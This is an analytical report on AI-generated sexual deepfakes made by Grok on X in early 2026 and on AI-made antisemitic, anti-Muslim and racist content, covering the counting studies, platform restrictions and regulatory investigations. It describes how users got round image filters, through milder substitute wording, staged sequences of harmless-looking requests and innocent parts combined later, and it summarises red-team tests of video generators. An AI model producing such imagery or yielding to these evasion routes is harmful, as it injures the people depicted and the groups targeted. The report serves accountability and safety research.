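On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. These counts include every image the account posted, sexual or not. They come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

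The timing suggests that Musk's posts helped set off the surge, but they didn't start the practice. Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt report that Musk's bikini picture reworked an image of the actor Ben Affleck that another user had already requested. The editing button was also only days old, and press coverage must have brought in more users as the week went on.

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that by 3 January complaints had piled up and Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post is weak evidence of what xAI knew or planned, since a chatbot generates the posts on that account.

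X then restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to 9 January. Time zones may explain the difference. The number of images fell sharply, but a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had found fake sexual images of herself on X and told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible already had paid, verified status. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, pointed out that payment details can help identify someone only after the image has been made, and that people can give false details.

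*Elon Musk’s X Partially Restricts Grok’s Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* says reporters at The Verge found that free accounts could still make sexualised edits despite the paid-only rule, using the "Edit Image" button, Grok's tab on X and the separate Grok app.

On 14 January, X announced a stricter restriction, which barred all users, including subscribers, from asking Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found afterwards that the account had mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

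### One public reply instead of four steps

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and publish a sexual fake of a real person. Someone had to find a capable tool (usually an undressing app or a specially adapted model), obtain and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private, and publish it elsewhere. Each step took some effort, and the gap between making and publishing the fake gave people a chance to stop.

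On X, a stranger could edit a photograph a woman had posted of herself and publish the result with a single reply. The stranger replied to her post, tagged Grok and described the change in a few plain words. Grok then edited the photograph and published the result in the same thread under its own name. The stranger did not have to save a file or find a place to host it, and the woman and everyone reading her post could see the picture. Other readers could also see exactly which words had worked.

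In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that people overwhelmingly used Grok under someone else's post. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post.

But that figure covers every kind of mention, including requests to check a claim. When Bouchaud had a language model sort the messages, at least a quarter were requests for images. The 97.5% therefore doesn't measure how many image requests concerned another person. Fontana and colleagues have better evidence on this. They examined 1,526 conversations from February and March in which a user asked for intimate imagery and Grok produced it. In all but 57, the user's wording referred to the person pictured as someone else.

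Most of the people requesting images seem to have been men. About 30% of the requesters' profile pictures showed a face, and software classed 83% of those faces as male. A first name appeared in 27% of the usernames, and 84% of those names were typically male. Each measure covers less than a third of the requesters and would be weak evidence alone, but the two agree closely.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok produced for about 8,500 users in the same eight days. Gemini, Google's AI model, classified 6% as showing public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Some were teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Other users then replied asking Grok for sexual or degrading versions, which it produced.

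Grok also lacked safeguards against extremist images. Bouchaud's set included Nazi flags, SS insignia, pictures of Adolf Hitler, and Islamic State propaganda with flags and executions. One user had asked Grok to replace one extremist flag with another, in words that a basic filter on requests should have caught. Bouchaud gives no count of these images, so the set doesn't show how often Grok made them. German and French law restricts the distribution of such material.

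### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how much of Grok's output was sexual range from 41% to 85%. Conger and colleagues estimate at least 41%, and Bouchaud estimates 53%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, in which 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose work Nolan describes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, 85% of everything it produced.

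| Who counted | Period | What counted as a hit | What it is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person of either sex in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 20,000 collected images | 53% |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | A man, woman or child in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million |
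| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | A sexual image of a woman | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, scaled to 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | A sexually suggestive or undressing image | Images posted by Grok's account that day | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |

The estimates are much closer when limited to women. Of the images that Bouchaud classed as minimal attire, 81% showed women, or 43% of the whole set. The Independent reported that CCDH's three million included almost two million images of women, which is a little over 40% of the 4.6 million. The New York Times figure is 41%. The New York Times total of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's three million largely because CCDH's total includes men.

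The close match is partly luck, because the teams covered different periods and used different tests for a sexual image. Six of Bouchaud's eight days fell before Musk's posts of 31 December, while the other two teams mostly measured the surge. Bouchaud used Gemini to assess clothing and confirmed the proportions by hand on 100 images. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to decide whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They describe their result as conservative. A picture of a woman on a beach in a swimsuit could count as sexual under Bouchaud's and CCDH's tests, but not necessarily under the newspaper's.

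Oh's 85% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour that day, whereas the New York Times total averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh may have sampled a quieter day or only part of the output, and in either case the percentage shouldn't be applied to the whole period. Her hourly figure is also lower than the others. CCDH's estimate comes to about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, and the newspaper's to about 8,300 of women alone.

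Oh also found that five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum that held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Both comparisons cover only public material. Grok published far more fakes than undressing apps did, but nobody knows whether it made more, because the apps return their pictures privately.

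None of the four counts measured consent, so a woman who asked to see herself in a different swimsuit would be counted along with one whose harasser had asked. Self-requested images were probably a small minority, judging by the 57 in 1,526 that Fontana and colleagues found later, but no one checked in January. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the automated monitor described earlier, nevertheless gives the number of "non-consensual" images as around three million. That figure is CCDH's estimate, and the sample behind it cannot show how many of the images were non-consensual.

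### The estimate for children

CCDH's figure of about 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 pictures. Those were the images in the sample of 20,000 that appeared to show a sexualised child, and the scaling is simple:

- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%
- 0.505% of about 4.62 million images = about 23,300

A different random sample would have contained a few more or a few fewer. The standard error of the percentage is the square root of (0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000), which is about 0.05 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% range of 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. (For the three million sexualised images of all kinds, the same calculation gives a margin of only about 30,000, so chance in the sampling hardly matters there.)

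This range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in classification, which can matter a great deal for something so rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 400 of the other images, it would produce about 50 false hits, half of the 101. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). A spokesperson told South West Londoner that people had also reviewed the sample (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). Human review removes false hits if the reviewers check every flagged image, but it finds missed ones only if they check the rest as well.

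The range also doesn't reflect the difficulty of telling a person's age from a picture. The women in Bouchaud's set had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many images must have been close to the line between a teenager and a young adult. Reviewers could easily mistake teenagers for young adults, or young adults for teenagers.

Bouchaud's figures suggest a lower rate. Gemini classified 2% of those 20,000 images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, mostly not in a sexual way. Bouchaud reviewed the images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Both results could be right, because most of the sample dated from before the surge and CCDH's definition also included boys and sexual poses.

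A sexualised image of a child is not necessarily illegal either, because laws vary by country and CCDH included images of children in swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that figure is the middle of CCDH's estimate, and CCDH's research category is broader than the legal one.

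The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse online, reports in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) that it found criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum. The images were more extreme than the pictures then known from X. The forum's users said that Grok had made them, and the attribution depends on their word.

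On 15 January, a day after the second restriction, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner.

### Whether the limits held

AI Forensics repeated its measurement after the restrictions and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is the best evidence that X's measures worked, because the same organisation measured the same thing before and after. Much of the improvement must have come from the paid-only rule or from unannounced changes, because X did not announce its ban on revealing images until the 14th.

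With Wired magazine, the organisation also found that people could make far more explicit images on Grok's website and app than on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing pictures of real people after 14 January. xAI still let people make such images after X had dealt with the most visible part of the problem.

Fontana and colleagues give the most detailed account of what remained on X. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request it, but X refused. So they set up ten accounts that opened the public page of Grok's replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. The accounts collected 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them.

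The researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 of those. They ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that can interpret images, on each one to check whether the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and whether Grok had supplied it. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher read all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users seemed to be asking for images of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

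About 42% of the model's hits were therefore false alarms. This is a reason for some caution about the January counts, because people checked only some of the images or the extent of checking is unclear. People also found the judgement hard. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and reached agreement scores of 0.73 and 0.74 out of 1. They disagreed about whether an image was intimate, whether the person was real, and whether the before and after pictures showed the same person.

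The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so the drop between them should not be attributed to the restrictions. CCDH counted pictures that looked sexual, including any with swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which Grok fulfilled an explicit request. They have no data from before January and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They do establish that the abuse continued after X announced measures to stop it. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up slightly more than 6% of the image conversations.

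Their breakdown of the requests suggests how users got around the rules. Users specifically asked for swimwear in place of someone's clothes, the example X had named in its ban, in only 5% of the confirmed cases. They asked for clothes to be made more revealing in 60%, for a change to a sexualised outfit (a category that can include bikinis) in 54%, and for clothing to be removed or more skin exposed in 42%. Most conversations fell into more than one category. Some users asked for a different pose or transparent fabric, or supplied a second picture of a costume to copy, so the text alone showed little of what they wanted. A filter that looks for particular words would miss many of these requests. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents by a researcher named Lefkowitz, which found that users substituted milder terms to evade the safeguards.

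Simple enforcement could have done more. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of them. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. By then X had limited image requests to paying subscribers, so it presumably had payment details for these people.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and the model's labels for this almost always matched those of human reviewers. Fontana and colleagues also report that 23% were private individuals, but this figure is a rough guide at best because the model matched the human reviewers on people's public role only 52% of the time.

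The study covers only what Grok posted publicly on X. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (June 2026), a French account of a Wired investigation, covers the Grok.com website. Reporters found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician still accessible there five months after xAI had announced its restrictions. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

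### How the companies responded

When Nolan asked xAI about the restrictions in January, it replied with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". A representative of X said the company was "looking into" the restrictions. Neither company answered the New York Times. In mid-January, X publicly declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content.

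Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But xAI's software made these pictures and xAI's account published them, whereas uploaded pictures are made elsewhere. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that this was the first time a platform was itself generating non-consensual pornography at scale. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to pictures the site's own chatbot creates.

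As X faced a possible ban in Britain, Musk said the country wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

X had some commercial reason to let the trend continue. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that the Washington Post obtained and Vergnolle cites.

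### Investigations and lawsuits at the end of 2026

SpaceDaily reported that by 22 January several countries had banned Grok and authorities in India, Malaysia and France had opened inquiries. Eleven months after the surge, neither of the two main European investigations had produced a decision.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later (Ofcom, 2026). After the second restriction, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept the case, which concerns only X, open. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026), so it can examine how X handled the images but not how xAI built the tool. Two weeks later it announced that staff would test X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts.

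Ofcom last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), on 14 October. It has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some age-restricted material. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, which remain central to the investigation.

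Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step at which it would formally accuse X of a breach and X could respond. It promised another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious continuing cases it can ask a court to block the site in the UK.

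Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator's pace before Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October, saying it did not know what Grok had done until the investigation began (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Some of this was public from the start, because Grok had posted its images openly, and Bouchaud had analysed 20,000 of them by 5 January. But outsiders could not see how X had assessed the risk, which is what Ofcom must legally judge.

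The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January it announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the site in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report each year on the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle considers Grok either part of X or a related system, and thinks X should have covered it in either case, though X could argue that Grok belongs to a separate service. As of 3 December, the Commission had not reached a decision. An EU ban on AI undressing tools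 took effect the same week, but Vergnolle doubts that it will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the existing law.

French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites.

Masnick and Bode describe a US lawsuit in which several people shown in the images seek to hold xAI liable. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. The suit also alleges that xAI reported the case to the national clearing house for such material but sent only the original photograph, then failed to answer when police asked for the generated images. No court has tested these claims yet. Clubic reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which took over xAI in February, told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded the equivalent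 of €460 million.

In July xAI sued a user whom police had arrested over sexual images of children made with Grok. The company argues that its terms of service require him to cover its costs from his victims' lawsuits. xAI says in its complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the clearing house, leading to at least 244 arrests. Those totals cover half a year of enforcement, so they cannot show how many of the people who used Grok's account in January faced any consequence.

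## Antisemitic, anti-Muslim and racist images and videos on social media

Grok's image editor mostly harmed particular people whose photographs strangers had altered. Other AI images and videos attack whole groups, and the people in them usually don't exist. Researchers and reporters have documented three sets of this hateful content: antisemitic posts, mostly in English; anti-Muslim images in India; and videos about migrants and Muslims in Europe. (Hateful text that a chatbot writes itself, as Grok did in July 2025, is a different problem.)

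| Field | Antisemitic posts | Anti-Muslim images in India | Racist videos in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Social media users, mostly unidentified | 297 Hindu nationalist accounts, and some media outlets | Far-right activists, politicians, and accounts seeking sales or clicks |
| Target | Jews | Muslims, often women | Migrants, Muslims and other minorities |
| Output | Cartoon-style videos, fake news reports, songs | Mostly images | Videos of migrants being killed, or of cities they have "taken over" |
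| Production route | Plain request to a public service, where the tool is known | Probably the same | The same for a few videos; unknown for most |
| Spread | 307 posts, 30.3 million views | 1,326 posts, 24.5 million views | Almost 8.5 million views for one group of TikTok videos; millions for the city videos |
| How it came to light | Monitoring by a nonprofit | Study by a research centre | News investigations |
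| Attribution | Good for the tool if the post has a watermark; weak for the person | Good for the accounts that posted; weaker for makers and tools | Good for the politicians who shared videos; weak for the makers |

### How CyberWell found 307 posts

The antisemitic set comes from *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors social media for hatred of Jews and reports what it finds to the platforms. CyberWell used its software and keyword searches to find candidate posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Trained analysts then checked whether each post was antisemitic, whether it might break the platform's rules, and whether it was made with AI.

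They confirmed 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. The analysts had also searched in French and Arabic, but found much less there.

All but five of the posts (98.4%) date from June 2025 or later. CyberWell calls this a turning point and links it to the 12-day war between Israel and Iran that month. New tools probably contributed too. Google launched the latest version of its video generator, Veo, in Britain in May, and OpenAI released Sora 2, which adds speech and sound to its videos, on 30 September.

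Some of the increase is probably real, because CyberWell had been monitoring AI content since the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and would presumably have noticed many such posts in early 2025. But during the war CyberWell was flagging copies of one song for mass removal, and that song makes up a significant share of the set. The 98.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast antisemitic AI content grew overall.

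### How anyone knows that a post is AI-made

To identify AI-generated content, the analysts looked for platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws in the picture, and captions in which users said they had used AI. Watermarks are the best of these clues. Some videos carried the Sora logo and the maker's username, and this mark remained when other people reposted them. CyberWell used it to find videos by one Sora user on at least three TikTok accounts.

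Google's AI tools add a watermark called SynthID. *Video of ‘asylum seeker’ saying he wants ‘more money and more freedom’* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a clip that contained this watermark, which suggests that somebody made it with Google's tools. A missing SynthID watermark proves little, since other companies' tools don't add it.

CyberWell names Sora, Veo 3, Grok and the music generator Suno as tools used to make the posts but doesn't say how many came from each. All four are commercial services, perhaps because their output is easier to identify. Someone who makes a convincing image with an open-weight model can leave out the watermark and any caption disclosing that it is AI-generated, and analysts would then tend to miss the post.

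People also pass off AI images as evidence. After the shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, a Facebook user posted an AI-generated picture of a woman painting blood onto one of the injured men, to suggest that he had faked his wounds. The user added a screenshot to persuade readers that the picture was real.

### Songs, cartoons and fake news reports

Of the posts CyberWell analyzed, 33.2% depict Jews as greedy, 21.5% deny or mock the Holocaust, and 21.2% contain violent rhetoric tied to a news event.

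CyberWell flagged "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", a song one person made with Suno in which Jews are told that they deserve to bleed. Other users spread it across all the major platforms, in one case with pictures of wartime destruction in Israel.

In January 2025, people were posting comments that joked about things "promised" to Jews 3,000 years ago, to mock the Jewish claim to the land of Israel. By July, someone had used Veo 3 to turn the joke into a video in which a visibly Jewish man claims a stranger's watch, then a chair, a wallet and the Moon. In December, a user on X applied the joke to a rabbi who had died at Bondi Beach.

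Other posts imitate trailers for Pixar's animated films. In one, made with Sora, a light-hearted cartoon Hitler appears in a concentration camp while Jewish children try to escape. Another, with more than 66,500 views, advertises toy-like merchandise based on the machinery of the Holocaust.

CyberWell thinks the makers design these formats to appeal to children, but adults watch Pixar parodies too, so the style doesn't prove who the makers had in mind. CyberWell also found nearly 60,000 TikTok videos that used an AI-made audio clip blaming Israel for the September 11 attacks. It analysed some of these videos, but the 60,000 are not part of its dataset. The videos were often about games such as Roblox and Minecraft, and many children watch videos about Roblox.

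One Instagram account specialised in fake news reports. It accounted for 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views, averaging roughly 330,000 views a post, compared with 85,000 for the other accounts. One report, presented as a *Good Morning America* segment, denied the Holocaust and received 162,300 likes. The account's profile linked to antisemitic merchandise.

### What the platforms removed

CyberWell gives the removal rates as percentages, from which the approximate number of posts can be worked out:

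| Platform | Posts in the set | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram (both owned by Meta) | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

According to CyberWell's press release (2026), these rates cover content that had been reported to the platforms. They don't show how much hateful material the platforms find themselves.

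CyberWell thinks TikTok and Meta removed a larger share of the posts because their rules deal explicitly with AI content. The mix of posts probably matters too, because platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence, while most of what stayed up on YouTube was stereotypes and Holocaust mockery. The removal rate for X is based on only 25 posts, although CyberWell found a similarly low rate there in a larger 2025 study.

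CyberWell also argues that platforms often removed posts too late, which it infers from the high view counts of posts they eventually took down. That is plausible, but the times of removal would be better evidence.

Violent posts made up 33.2% of the set and received 33.7% of the views, so CyberWell's figures don't support the press release's claim that the most extreme material "spread the fastest and reached the widest audiences". Violent posts did receive 41.4% of the likes, comments and shares, so people reacted to them more often than to the other posts.

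CyberWell found that violent content was more than twice as common in this set as in ordinary antisemitic posts, but copies of a single war song may explain much of the difference.

### Disputes over what counts

CyberWell uses the working definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Most of the definition's 11 examples mention Israel. Critics, including Kenneth Stern, who led the original drafting, object that institutions use the definition to suppress criticism of Israel. In 2021 a group of scholars published an alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which leaves more room for such criticism. Supporters of the IHRA definition reply that hostility to Israel is often a cover for hostility to Jews.

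The dispute has limited relevance to this dataset. The analysts assigned 75.6% of the posts to the example about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and 33.2% to the one about killing or harming Jews. A post can fall under both, and neither example depends on a view of Israel. A film trailer that mocks the gas chambers would be antisemitic under any serious definition.

Some posts are harder to judge. The "3,000 years ago" videos mock a territorial claim that people can legitimately dispute, but they do so by showing a Jew in religious dress as a thief. Another user posted an AI picture of Donald Trump in a skullcap and sidelocks, with a joke that Venezuela's oil had been promised to him. The user seems to have been attacking American policy, and used a Jewish stereotype to do so. CyberWell doesn't report how often its analysts agreed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 307 posts are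 borderline.

Many posts carry tags such as "satire" or "dark humor", which CyberWell regards as a way to avoid moderation. The tag alone doesn't show whether a post is satire or an attempt to avoid moderation. *How AI generated images fuel anti Muslim anti migrant sentiment online*, by Tell MAMA, a British group that records anti-Muslim incidents, describes a self-styled "comedy page" that posted an AI video of someone shooting refugees in a dinghy. The video, which had about 129,000 views, has no clear satirical target.

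Some posts are genuine satire, and others are counter-speech, in which people repost a hateful image to criticise it. An automatic filter may mistake both for hateful posts. View counts also include people who watched in disgust.

### Anti-Muslim images in India

For *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), researchers at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington-based group, selected 297 public accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook rather than searching by keyword. The accounts had large followings and regularly posted hateful content in Hindi or English. The group's announcement, *New Report* (2025), describes them as Hindu nationalist. On these accounts, the researchers found 1,326 AI-generated images and videos attacking Muslims, posted between May 2023 and May 2025.

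This is a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers chose accounts because they were likely to have what they wanted to study. Such a sample is useful for learning how committed propagandists use a new tool, but it can't be used to estimate how common such images are in India.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate looked at the same accounts across two years, which makes its study more useful for seeing change over time. It found few AI images in 2023 and a sharp rise from June 2024. The number peaked in September 2024, during a conspiracy theory about Muslims and the railways, and again in March 2025, when pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli were popular. Like the fake Pixar trailers, the Ghibli-style images made violence look harmless or funny. The Center thinks OpenAI helped the use of such images spread by putting its image generator into ChatGPT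 in September 2023.

The main themes were:

- sexualised pictures of Muslim women
- conspiracy theories
- dehumanising images, such as snakes in skullcaps, and calls to exclude Muslims
- violence against Muslims in an attractive or everyday style

The dehumanising and exclusionary category made up 23.4% of the images, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The stereotypes in the images are old, and Khan, a co-author of the study, told the Free Press Journal that "AI is not creating new hate but automating existing hate." Three Hindu nationalist news outlets, OpIndia, Sudarshan News and Panchjanya, also made and spread such images. These outlets are more established than most of the actors behind the antisemitic material.

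The study's total of 27.3 million "engagements" includes 24.5 million views, although ThePrint reported it all as likes, comments, reposts and shares. Instagram had far more of the remaining interactions, about 2.8 million, than X did. With views included, X is far ahead because it accounts for nearly all the recorded views.

Platforms removed only one of 187 reported anti-Muslim posts, while X, Facebook and Instagram together removed 82 of the 140 antisemitic posts in CyberWell's set. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that platforms protect Jews better than Muslims. CyberWell is an official Meta partner whose job is to flag such posts, and the two sets differ in language, date and content. It would be worth testing the difference by having one organisation report comparable posts in the same way.

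### Who spread the European videos

A 2025 video shows London in 2050, with Big Ben smouldering above piles of rubbish and crowds in Islamic dress. The British far-right leader Tommy Robinson reposted it in June, and his post got more than half a million views, according to Malpas's report for the news agency AFP, *AI tools ‘exploited’ for racist European city videos*. The Austrian radical nationalist Martin Sellner and the Belgian member of parliament Sam van Rooy also shared similar videos. Such videos illustrate the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that Western elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants.

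Politicians also posted such videos under their own names. Silvia Sardone, an Italian member of the European Parliament, posted a dystopian video of Milan in April and asked whether people really wanted that future. For the Dutch election in October, Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom released a video called "Netherlands in 2050" that showed women in headscarves.

The pseudonymous creator of the videos Robinson reposted seems to have been motivated by money. The creator sells courses on making AI clips and recommends conspiracy theories as a "great" topic for attracting clicks. TikTok has banned the account.

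*New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025) identified 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos while advertising goods through TikTok's shopping service, usually for a commission of up to 20%. In one clip, posted by an account selling iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies, soldiers on a beach shoot at a dinghy. The most popular video, with nearly four million views, came from an account selling energy drinks and air fryer liners. TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau contacted it, and said that three of the accounts had made sales. Five videos had what looked like a watermark from Google's Veo, but the Bureau couldn't identify the tool used to make most of the videos.

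A larger business operated from Sri Lanka. In November 2025 *Hate for profit*, an analysis the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did with the same reporters, identified 128 Facebook pages and groups with more than 1.6 million followers in total. These published anti-migrant posts about Britain, often made with AI, apparently purely for profit.

The motives of the people involved affect what would stop them. Taking away commissions and advertising income could put the shopping accounts and the Sri Lankan network out of business, but it would do little to stop Sellner or Wilders. A politician who posts under a real name is easy to identify, and opponents can respond. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, Italy's opposition parties did so in April 2025 by filing a complaint about the League, Sardone's party, over AI images of dark-skinned men attacking women and police.

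The groups also overlap. The Instagram account with the fake news reports both promoted an ideology and sold merchandise. The London videos came from a creator seeking customers and were then passed on to an activist with a cause. In a study that classifies cases by motive, as Marchal and colleagues' did, a video of soldiers shooting migrants would count as profit-driven if its maker was selling walkie-talkies.

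Incident databases don't handle this material well. OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used to Spread Racist Narratives in Europe* counts the city videos as one incident, although several people made and shared them over many months. Another record, OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Spread Hate and Violence Online, Sparking Outrage*, is based on near-identical articles from August 2025 about a general trend. In both cases the software classified the harm as having already occurred, mainly because many people had seen the videos.

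### Ordinary tools and innocent-looking parts

People needed little technical skill to make these posts. Where the tool is known, it was usually a public service that turns a written request into a video, picture or song.

Guardrails tend to screen for slurs, explicit violence and well-known symbols. Much of this material gets past these guardrails because each part looks harmless on its own, such as a man in religious dress or a pile of coins. The hateful meaning comes from combining the parts, or from a caption or soundtrack the maker adds later. Makers also use coded references that members of an online subculture recognise but a general filter may miss.

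Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher at Northwestern University's campus in Qatar, tried this with ChatGPT. Malpas reports that it refused to show ethnic groups in degrading ways but accepted a series of milder requests. The final picture showed ragged, bearded men rowing through rubbish on the Thames, with mosques dominating the skyline.

Other posts combine AI output with real photographs or footage. During the 2025 New York mayoral election, a user on X had Grok animate a photograph of the candidate Zohran Mamdani eating with Orthodox Jews. The video added a crying child carrying a jug of blood, a reference to the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children for ritual purposes. CyberWell describes another video that blamed Jews and Israelis for wildfires in Argentina and mixed AI scenes with genuine footage.

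### What tests add

All the posts described so far reached the public. Researchers have also tested generators directly, which produces hateful output but no incident.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran 50 prompts through four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025. The prompts covered antisemitic myths, extremist slogans and references to mass shooters. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* gives the number of refusals:

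| Generator | Refused (of 50) | Produced a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 | 40% |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 10 | 80% |
| Character-3 (Hedra) | 2 | 96% |
| Sora 1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 100% |

ADL's headline figure of "at least 40%" is the result for the strictest tool. Across all four tools, 158 of the 200 attempts produced a video.

Not all 158 videos were effective propaganda. Some only loosely matched the request, and Sora 1 couldn't produce spoken slogans because it makes no sound. Several prompts relied on names or abbreviations that most viewers wouldn't recognize. Sora 2's score may partly reflect fixes for particular prompts, because ADL had shared several of them with OpenAI after an earlier test.

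Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used a language model to rewrite news photo captions as requests for harmful images. They gave the requests to five open-weight image generators with the external filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, with at least four ratings for each.

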